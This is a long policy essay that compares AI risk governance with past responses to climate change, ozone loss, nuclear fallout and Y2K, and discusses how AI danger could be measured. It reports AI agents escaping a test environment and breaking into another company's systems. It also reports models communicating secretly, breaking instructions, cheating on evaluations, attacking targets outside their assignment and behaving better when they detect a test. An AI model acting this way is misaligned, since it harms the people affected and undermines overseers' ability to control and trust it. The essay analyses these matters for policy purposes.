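Partisan division explains less of the early delay than people often assume. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in 1988 to fight the greenhouse effect, and senators of both parties voted together in the 1997 vote. Partisan division helps explain why later American policies did not last. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 without any Republican votes, and a Republican Congress cut many of them back in 2025.

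AI has so far divided Americans less neatly by party than climate change has. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden, both supported the call to prohibit superintelligence. But Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, thinks AI safety is becoming a political issue, and cites Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. Action on climate change also had support in both parties at first, so AI safety's bipartisan support may not last.

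### Fewer producers, less time

A few companies and governments could agree on limits for AI much faster than nearly 200 countries can reach a consensus on climate change, but they may also have far less time. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005, 17 years after the IPCC was founded. Schwab suggests that AI could compress decades of risk into a few rounds of training by 2027. That date may well be too early, but even a danger ten years away would leave less time than Kyoto took.

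Waiting also has different effects in the two cases. A late cut in emissions still prevents some warming, and clean energy became much cheaper while governments delayed. Restraining AI will probably become harder as better chips and methods bring in more developers, so governments that wait could lose the advantage of dealing with only a few producers. A later agreement would also be useless if a system had permanently escaped human control.

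The climate campaigner also thinks that people working on AI should prepare society for harm as well as trying to prevent it. For years many climate activists regarded adaptation, such as building flood defences, as a kind of surrender. Al Gore dismissed it as laziness in 1992 and changed his mind by 2008, but by then many places had gone too long without the protection they needed. The advice is sensible for cyberattacks and job losses, but it is harder to say how society could prepare for an AI system that nobody could stop.

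### What cheap solar power changed

A more hopeful reading of the climate case is based on the falling price of clean technology. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did in 2023, and no government could have persuaded voters to rely on them. Germany, Japan and later China subsidised them while they were still expensive. As production grew, prices fell so far that people with no interest in the climate began to buy panels. Battery prices have fallen too, by about 90% since 2010. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China, which for years refused binding targets.

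Politics helped create this technology, which then made stronger policies easier to pass. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Regulation has also worked in some places. Emissions covered by the European carbon market have fallen by about 47%, even though regulators issued too many permits at first and their price crashed. But this progress came decades after the Charney report, and the new technology does not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

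With a similar fall in cost, AI developers could make a reliably controllable system as cheaply as an unreliable one, without making it less capable. They would then choose the safer system for ordinary commercial reasons. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* calls this unlikely, and therefore suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model.

Research on getting models to follow instructions was progress of this kind, but customers could see the improvement, just as someone who buys solar panels can compare electricity bills. Customers cannot easily see whether a model would resist being switched off in some rare situation, so they have little reason to pay extra for one that would not.

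Dahlgren is more optimistic about the technical problem. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who once thought preventing misalignment would take deep new insights. He now thinks about 40 measures, none especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem. If he is right, safer AI may already be fairly cheap, and the main thing missing is political will. Developers might still not take the measures unless forced to. Companies often fail to insulate their buildings even when it would save them money, which is one reason climate policy has had to rely on mandates as well as prices.

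## The view that no precedent fits, or that no mobilization is needed

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Within days, the heads of several rival companies backed slower AI development.

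Many commentators thought the push to slow AI down was an overreaction, but their reasons conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI an ordinary technology that society can handle by ordinary means. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the extinction scenario comes from science fiction. Niall Ferguson mocked the rush to slow down, yet he thinks the danger is real and that no earlier invention resembles AI.

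### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean they think it will be unimportant. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as something like a separate species, which they say both optimists and pessimists do.

AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI will change jobs slowly. Before a company can use a new AI ability, someone has to build a product around it, and the company has to reorganise its work and satisfy regulators. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that none of this slows down criminals. Its argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover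 from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he accepts their economic argument, since growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. But he thinks AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, which justifies extraordinary steps such as stopping a company from releasing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such steps tempt governments because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. They warn that if governments keep neglecting resilience, they will have to resort to more onerous and less effective measures, such as trying to stop AI from spreading.

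This is an argument against restraint more than against mobilization. Resilience requires years of funding, and the work would be much like the Y2K repairs.

The security expert Bruce Schneier gives a practical reason to prefer it. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he claims that small open models, especially several working together, are already as good as the frontier ones. People can run them at home without safeguards, so he thinks that having commercial models report malicious users would gain defenders a few months at best. But Mozilla repaired Firefox while Anthropic was withholding Mythos from wide release, which suggests that even a temporary limit can give defenders time to become more resilient.

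Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, also wants to start with ordinary law. In *Slippery slop* (2026), she points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies. She would add mandatory testing and independent supervision, and would consider breaking up the largest companies. She cites railways and nuclear energy as powerful technologies that America regulated successfully.

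The evidence that fits the normal-technology view least well comes from AI research itself. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude model had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Narayanan replied that this did not mean an "intelligence explosion" was close. He argued that many software teams now have AI write almost all their code but still need engineers, and that it is unclear whether users have gained much. He expects people to hand over every task they can specify and to remain the bottleneck for the work between those tasks. He predicts that even full automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break.

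His prediction could be proved wrong in the next few years. That would happen if the share of research that Claude leads approached 100% and AI progress then sped up several times over.

So far the evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave two unpublished research questions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Then in November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic had since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

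If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence against the belief that these systems are just "a word guessing program", as the writer Cory Doctorow calls them in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026). It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because most research can't be checked line by line by a computer, as a proof can, and Narayanan already accepts that AI may soon overcome its present limits in creativity and judgement.

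Narayanan also identifies a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, as the point where human control could break down. He would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that people who expect superintelligence soon are making claims about both where AI is heading and how fast. Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and supporters of a ban is about speed.

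Narayanan and Kapoor should change their minds about misuse if attackers keep gaining on defenders despite heavy spending on resilience. Nobody can test this yet because, by their own account, governments have been reluctant to spend. Hurried defence may also cause problems. In *AI #195*, Zvi describes a rise in computer failures in November 2026, some of which the affected organisations blamed on rushed security updates.

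### The case that the alarm is mistaken

A reply to Miotti in Persuasion attacks the reasoning behind a ban on superintelligence. Its writer, a veteran of the computer industry, regards intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty, and points out that a machine can pass the bar exam without being fit to practise law. The writer also argues that self-improvement is not new, because computers have translated short commands into thousands of operations for decades and instructing a chatbot in English is the latest stage. Almost every process of improvement, the writer adds, eventually stops. The reply gives the least space to the idea that machines will develop their own goals, which it treats as a staple of science fiction.

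Even if nobody can measure a system's intelligence, most of the danger remains, because the system can still break into a hospital's network. The comparison with programming languages is weak because a translation program does what a programmer specified, whereas Claude now leads some of the research that will shape its successors. Improvement surely stops somewhere, but it could stop well above human ability.

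The writer also claims that a ban would do harm, because the same AI that might design a virus could speed up a vaccine, and AI could help against asteroids or climate change. This is a good argument against stopping all AI development, but a weaker one against a ban that spares specialised tools. The writer still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. In practice, that is quite close to the licensing that Schwab proposed based on the climate record.

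An incident in July 2026 challenged this view. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), Kaplan blames the people who ran the test. They had switched off the model's safety controls, which he considers reasonable, and one program had launched about a thousand copies to work on separate problems. But he says the environment was so badly built that it showed incompetence and negligence. He accepts that AI products can be dangerous, as a toy can choke a child, but considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

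Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm wrote Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026). They also see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, but they are more worried than Kaplan because the agents had communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating. They write that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware.

Kaplan may well be right about who was to blame. But operators lose control of a system if it does something they did not intend and the barriers around it fail, even if it has no wish to escape. Both happened in July. The cheating also counts against the Persuasion reply's claim that chatbots are more transparent than older software because people can read their deliberations.

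Kaplan objects to any description of these systems as having intentions, so it is hard to say what would persuade him that he was wrong. But he blames the testers for what happened in July, and he could not do that if agents broke out of a competently built environment with the usual safety controls on.

Other critics question the motives of those giving the warnings. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so that reporters treat its employees as the natural experts and ignore outside critics. According to Ferguson, the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want to form a cartel and limit their legal liability. On the other side, *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly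 to wishful thinking. None of these suspicions, even if correct, would settle how dangerous AI is.

### False alarms and costly overreactions

Sceptics also argue from past warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as disasters that people expected to end civilisation, and asks why people want such predictions so much more often than disasters occur. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* (2026) suggests that people attach a general mood of doom to one object after another. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares fear of AI extinction to panic over Covid, but the comparison is awkward because Covid killed millions of people.

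People often fear new technology, but they have seldom expected it to end the world. Some Victorian doctors thought that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad. In 1889 New Yorkers demanded that electricity companies bury their overhead wires after a wire killed a lineman in full view of the street, which was a sensible response to a real hazard. Palladium itself finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. In 2008 a lawsuit claimed that a new particle accelerator near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly disagreed, whereas AI researchers are divided over the risk of catastrophe from AI.

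Another problem with the list of failed predictions is that nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true, so the list would contain only failures whether the dangers had been small or humanity had been lucky. Nuclear war is still possible, and some kinds of pollution shrank because people acted on the warnings. Palladium grants that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning. A columnist who grew up with nuclear drills and later warnings about the climate judged the AI scenarios that way in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026). He found them more plausible than the climate ones, but describes himself as not yet convinced.

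Restrictions on nuclear power are a better warning, because the reaction did measurable harm. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Germany shut about half its nuclear capacity, and later the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal power and imports replaced most of the electricity lost in the first round of closures. They put the cost at €3 to 8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by coal pollution. The American case is less clear, because orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Fear of radiation therefore explains only part of the decline.

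Germany's decision looks bad because coal is more dangerous than nuclear power and because decades of operation had shown roughly how bad reactor accidents get. Restraint on AI could have a similar result if it drove customers to more careless developers abroad or held back medicines that would have saved many lives. But AI has no comparable operating record, since developers replace their models every few months. If AI abilities levelled off, and agents then ran in thousands of companies for years without incidents much worse than those of 2026, fear of AI would start to look like fear of reactors. People would still argue, as they do about Y2K, over whether precautions had prevented anything worse.

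### A danger without a precedent

Ferguson's view of AI risk has changed a lot. In 2025 he mocked the historian Yuval Noah Harari for finding a market in doom, including doom from information technology. In August 2026 Ferguson wrote in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* that no earlier innovation, "from fire to the internet", had had the potential to replace humans altogether. The following month he described the evidence of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would do to achieve an objective as mind-blowing.

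People who think AI has no precedent argue that an AI system could work against efforts to control it. CFCs and asteroids do not react to what people do about them, but an AI system that pursues a goal may treat a safeguard as an obstacle and look for a way around it. If it also helps to build its successor, it may pass on a fault to a system that people find harder to check. On this view, success against dangers that do not react is weak evidence about the chances of success against AI.

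Nuclear deterrence may not apply to AI either. *We’re all going to die?* (2026), by a political scientist, notes that deterrence requires being able to hurt an opponent, and that it works much better on states than on terrorists. It is unclear whether anyone could deter an AI. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do. He thought that treating threats to survival as national security matters could make them worse.

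But some of these features have appeared before, separately. Bacteria evolve resistance to drugs, and the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for years. The combination seems new, as does a hazard that can help develop its own replacement.

The argument that no precedent fits also undermines pessimism drawn from history. If nothing resembles AI, the slow response to climate change is no better a guide than the fast response to the ozone hole, and failed predictions of catastrophe are not a guide either.

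Most AI policy concerns people's behavior, which has not changed much. American and Chinese officials would have to check on each other, as American and Soviet officials did after the 1963 test ban. Companies would still fear losing customers to competitors outside an agreement, the problem that the Montreal Protocol's trade rules addressed. They would also hesitate to share news of faults until a law protected them, as they did with the Y2K bug. A policy designer can borrow each of these measures without believing that AI resembles CFCs or nuclear bombs. The measures stop being useful where the problem is the AI system itself, because no past treaty shows how to inspect a model that can tell when someone is testing it.

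Someone who holds this view should reconsider if familiar safeguards kept working on much more capable systems, for instance if several generations of agents looked for ways out of well-built environments and found none. The escape in July is only modest evidence for the view, because the environment was poorly built.

### Preparing without confidence

Several of these writers distrust "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their 2024 essay arguing that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) explains that forecasters normally earn trust by making precise predictions that can later be checked, which nobody can do with extinction. He describes a project that also asks AI forecasters about smaller disasters, because people can observe those and learn from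 them. Its forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

Even a low probability can justify a good deal of preparation. A 0.1% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills a billion people amounts to a million expected deaths, so a programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 10,000 lives in expectation. But the same arithmetic will justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. It is more convincing for steps that are cheap, reversible and useful anyway than for a worldwide ban.

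RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed a strategy along these lines, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Because nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go, RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open now by investing in AI safety, preparing emergency plans and building the technology to verify agreements that governments may later want to sign. Verification equipment takes years to develop, so a government that waited until it was sure of the danger might have no way to check compliance with a treaty.

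## Whether AI danger can be measured

People who argued about the ozone layer and nuclear fallout had indicators, which are repeatable measurements that track how large a danger is and that opposing sides accept. Indicators gave them better evidence than P(doom) gives people arguing about AI. AI researchers publish plenty of numbers, but most track what models can do, and it is hard to infer from these how dangerous the models are.

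### Ozone over Halley Bay

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. The chemists' official definition, IUPAC's *Dobson unit*, sets one unit equal to the amount of ozone overhead that would form a layer a hundredth of a millimetre thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C. A typical column of air holds about 300 units, or 3 millimetres, according to the British Antarctic Survey. The unit is named after G. M. B. Dobson, who designed the standard instrument, which compares ultraviolet light that ozone absorbs strongly with light that it absorbs weakly.

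Dobson expected spring ozone levels at Halley Bay, a British base in Antarctica, to resemble those in the Arctic, but the first readings, for September and October 1956, were about 150 units lower. He suspected the operator or the instrument until the same thing happened a year later. The cause was natural. Winds that circle the pole in winter last late into the Antarctic spring and keep ozone low until November. The readings gave later scientists a good baseline of about 300 units for a normal October at Halley.

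By 1983 the monthly average for ozone in spring had fallen below 200 Dobson units, according to the University of Reading, and in October 1996 it was 149. Observers had used the same type of instrument throughout, so they could be confident that a change in method had not caused the drop. The consistent instruments also helped answer doubters, who pointed to very low readings from a French base in 1958, before CFCs could have done much damage. The British Antarctic Survey replies that the French used a photographic method with errors of 20 to 50%, and that a Dobson instrument gave different readings at the time.

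According to a 2017 post on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, NASA's software flagged the low satellite readings that showed the ozone hole, and did not throw them away as a popular version of the story claims. The software flagged values below 180 units because nobody had recorded one below 200 and the sensor was not calibrated for them. NASA's team noticed the many flagged values for October 1983 when it processed the data the following year. It checked them against the only Antarctic ground readings it could get quickly, which came from the South Pole and showed about 300 units. Those readings were wrong because the South Pole group had read the wrong channels on its instrument, an error it reported only in 1986. The faulty comparison delayed NASA's team by months. By December 1984 the team trusted its own data enough to submit a paper to a conference, but Joseph Farman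 and his colleagues published their findings before the conference took place.

The readings showed that ozone was disappearing but not why. Scientists had three explanations: CFCs, a change in air circulation, and the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, American researchers flew a high-altitude aircraft from Chile into the hole to find out. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine destroys ozone, so its presence shows where this is happening.

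On 23 August the instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide south of 65 degrees, while ozone stayed flat. *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (Anderson, Brune and Proffitt, 1989) reports about 800 parts per trillion of the gas at that stage, with roughly 15% of the ozone gone. By 16 September the sun had returned, and ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, calls this some of the most compelling evidence against CFCs. A change in the winds could have lowered the ozone, but would not have produced that much chlorine monoxide. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September too, so the evidence could only help with the tighter limits that followed.

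### Strontium in milk and teeth

Fallout was harder to measure than ozone because the danger depended on how much of it had entered people's bodies. Strontium-90, one of its more dangerous ingredients, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and ends up in children's bones and teeth. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, a 1956 US Public Health Service report suggested that the area around St. Louis was a "hot spot" for radioactivity.

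Two years later the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed collecting baby teeth, which children lose anyway. That December, a committee of St. Louis scientists and citizens took up the idea. Volunteers handed out forms in schools, libraries and drugstores, and each child who gave a tooth received a button. The survey catalogued almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and about 300,000 by 1970. Washington University's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* records that a federal grant of $197,454 paid for the first five years of laboratory work, and that the committee never took an official position on nuclear testing, although many of its members opposed it.

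A tooth is useful evidence only if it matches the rest of the skeleton. Louise Reiss, the physician who directed the survey, reported on 20,439 teeth in *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), and found that teeth and bones growing in the same conditions take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio. Rosenthal, who analysed the teeth at Washington University, worked out how to relate each one to a period of the child's life:

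strontium-90 in the tooth = X × level before birth + Y × level after birth

All three quantities are per gram of calcium, and X and Y are the shares of the tooth's crown that form before and after birth. For a baby incisor, X is 0.32 and Y is 0.68. For a second molar, X is 0.05 and Y is 0.95, so the molar almost entirely reflects what the child drank and ate.

Accounts of the result differ because they compare different years. In 1963 the committee announced a thirty-fold rise since 1951. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* gives a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and in 1963, and Washington University gives a hundred-fold rise for births between 1945 and 1965. Teeth gave readings much more slowly than milk did. Children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969, so only the committee's figure could have influenced the test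 ban.

Other countries also tested baby teeth. In *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, Rytomaa followed the St. Louis method in Finland. He explains that milk was almost the only source of strontium-90 in the teeth, even though cows there filtered out about 95% of the strontium in their feed. The Swiss government has tested teeth from children born as early as 1950, and *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* credits its programme with reassuring people about their food after the Chernobyl accident.

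The St. Louis survey measured exposure. It did not follow the children's health, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* points out, and scientists went on arguing about how many people a given dose would harm.

### What the old readings had in common

| Indicator | Unit | Baseline | Path to harm | Who could repeat it |
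|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Dobson units | About 300 at Halley in October | Thinner ozone lets in ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer | Other ground stations, satellites |
| Strontium-90 in teeth | Radioactivity per gram of calcium | Children born before most of the tests | Fallout reaches milk, then bone | Any well-equipped laboratory |
| Carbon dioxide | Parts per million of air | About 280 before industry | The gas traps heat | Stations around the world |

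Repeated measurements also made it possible to check the instruments. When a crack in the ice closed Halley in 2017, Zhang, Solomon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the missing readings from satellite data in *On the use of satellite observations to fill gaps*. In tests, their method differed from the ground instrument by 1.1 units on average, give or take about 6. The method also showed that a new automatic instrument at the station probably did not match the old one.

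Asteroid danger has no single unit, so in 1999 astronomers adopted the Torino scale, which rates it from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of an impact with the energy it would release. The asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly reached 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area. Astronomers publish their observations, so anyone with the skill can check a rating. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe or how much damage it would do.

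A good indicator can establish whether a danger is growing without leading anyone to reduce it. Charles Keeling's record of atmospheric carbon dioxide is one of the best measurements in science, yet emissions kept rising for decades after he began it.

### Time horizons and capability indices

The nearest thing AI has to a Dobson unit is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models, times people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

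chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The horizon can be given in hours, a real unit that anyone can understand. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

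In June 2026 METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks by exploiting how they were scored. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under a treatment in between. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, as several groups estimate. By comparison, satellite measurements of ozone typically differ from those of the instrument at Halley by about 2%.

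More careful measurement would not remove this problem, because the right way to score cheating depends on what one wants to know. An employer deciding whether to give a model a month's work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about loss of control might find it more alarming than an honest success. Counting it as failure therefore gives the lowest number to behaviour that may be the most dangerous. A sceptic can quote 11 hours and a campaigner 270 without either misreporting the result.

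Capability indices combine many tests so that they do not depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave GPT-4 about 126 points on its index, GPT-5 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The index helps show whether progress is speeding up, but a point has no meaning outside it, so nobody can say what a model scoring 170 could do that a model scoring 160 could not.

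Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory. Both results are legitimate, so a treaty that set a limit at 80% would need to specify which software the test should use.

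### Thresholds, cyber ranges and incident counts

Some measures, such as dangerous-capability thresholds, are meant to track danger more closely. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can do it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level. For cyberattacks, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, and placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical that September.

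A threshold is clearly connected to harm, but deciding whether a model has crossed it takes judgement. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet concludes that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That conclusion may well be right, but another team could have reached a different one from the same test results, and outsiders cannot redo the assessment.

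In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on how far a version of GPT-6 Astra could get with attacks on simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked software suppliers outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one of the more useful AI measurements so far, because it concerns what a model did without being asked as well as what it could do. But every target was simulated and customers do not get the model in that form, so the figure does not show how likely such an attack is in ordinary use.

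Incident counts measure harm that has already happened. Stanford University's AI Index found 233 reported incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Volunteers and researchers compile such lists largely from news reports, so the total goes up when journalists pay more attention or when more people use AI, even if each use has become safer. Aviation authorities account for this by dividing accidents by flights or hours flown, but nobody publishes a comparable total of AI use. A count would also give little warning of an unprecedented disaster, just as the absence of deaths from large asteroids in recorded history doesn't help predict the size of the next one.

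### From ability to danger

These AI measures don't measure harm directly, but neither did the measures used in past cases, so this alone is not a sufficient objection. Strontium-90 in teeth and the thinning of the ozone layer were useful measures because scientists knew how the first could lead to illness and the second to skin cancer.

The path from a model's abilities to harm is fairly clear for criminal cyberattacks. A model finds a flaw, an attacker uses it, and a hospital loses its records. The damage still depends on how quickly defenders act, and they can also use models to find flaws, as Mozilla did. A rising score could therefore come with more attacks, fewer attacks or no change. Assessing the risk of loss of control also requires knowing what a model would try to do and whether its operators could stop it. Two models with the same time horizon could differ enormously in both respects.

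The other gap is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In a more direct experiment, described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers weakened the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

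Bad results on safety tests are more informative than good ones, because a model that behaves perfectly may be safe or may have detected the test. If a model attacks a supplier in a simulation, that is evidence that it can do so and sometimes will. Researchers can make tests more realistic, look inside the model, or monitor it in real use, but so far none of these methods has been good enough to rule out that a model behaved well because it detected the test.

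People who design thresholds can fairly reply that their imperfect measures have already changed what companies do, even though the field has not agreed on a unit for measuring danger. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers after rating it Critical, and the public version refuses advanced requests. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

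The reply is persuasive about individual releases but weaker as a basis for binding rules, because each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides what the results mean and can change the consequences. Semafor reported that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. CFC makers would have had similar control if they had run the instrument at Halley and decided how thin the ozone had to be to count as a hole.

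### What an accepted indicator would need

Testing could probably start most easily with cyberattacks, where the path to harm is clearest. Testers would need a large bank of secret tasks, and would have to decide how to treat cheating before seeing any results. They would also need to run old models on each new set of tasks, much as scientists check a new satellite against an older instrument, so developers would have to keep retired models available. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the St. Louis organisers' booklet, described the teeth that children were then losing as irreplaceable, and an early AI model is just as hard to replace once a company has deleted it.

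The harder step is to link scores to damage. Testers could publish a forecast with each score, such as how many serious break-ins to expect over the next six months, and then compare it with what happened. If the forecasts failed, people would know that the scores did not measure danger. Sceptics and campaigners would also have to say in advance which scores would change their minds.

Government institutes like the British one are the obvious candidates to run such a system, with independent groups such as METR repeating the measurements. China would probably not accept measurements made only by American and British testers, so at least one Chinese laboratory would have to get the same results. The St. Louis study is a useful model for dividing the work. The federal government paid for it, a university took the measurements, and a committee with no official position on nuclear testing explained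 the results to the public.

The main obstacle is access. Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's consent, whereas anyone with a Dobson instrument could measure ozone. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Until such arrangements are routine, researchers can partly work around the problem by using open-weight models. Any laboratory can download the same model and repeat a test on it, so researchers could check their methods in public, although the models they tested would lag behind the most capable systems.

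An indicator for loss of control would probably have to come from real use, where models have less chance to behave well just for a test. Developers could report how many serious unauthorised actions their agents take per million tasks to a public body that audits the figures, which would provide a baseline. Companies would need legal protection for honest reports, as they did with Y2K. The rate would still not include actions that a system hid from the people monitoring it.

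## What restraint would cost compared with past remedies

Even with an accepted measure of AI's dangers, a government would still have to work out how much to give up to reduce them. In 1987 the Reagan administration was divided over the ozone treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted strict controls and the budget office did not. According to Sunstein, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument. It found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's own figures. Economists have begun to make similar calculations for AI, but their inputs are much less reliable.

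### What the earlier remedies cost

The table below converts costs to 2025 dollars using American consumer prices and compares each with one year's output at the time. All figures are approximate.

| Remedy | Estimated cost | In 2025 dollars | Share of one year's output | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out, United States | $21 billion | $63 billion | 0.5% (US) | Makers and users of CFCs |
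| CFC phase-out, world | $235 billion | $470 billion | 0.7% (world) | Makers and users, with aid from richer countries |
| Y2K repairs, United States | $100 billion | $190 billion | 1% (US) | Owners of computers |
| Y2K repairs, world | $300 to 600 billion | $580 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 to 2% (world) | Owners of computers |
| NASA's planetary defence | Up to about $300 million a year | About the same | 0.001% (US) | American taxpayers |
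| DART | $325 million | $360 million | 0.001% (US) | American taxpayers |
| Moving nuclear tests underground | No reliable total | Unknown, probably small | Unknown | Defence budgets |
| Limiting warming to 2°C | 1.3 to 2.7% of output in 2050 | $1.6 to 3.2 trillion a year at today's output | 1.3 to 2.7% (world) | Energy users, taxpayers, owners of fossil fuels |

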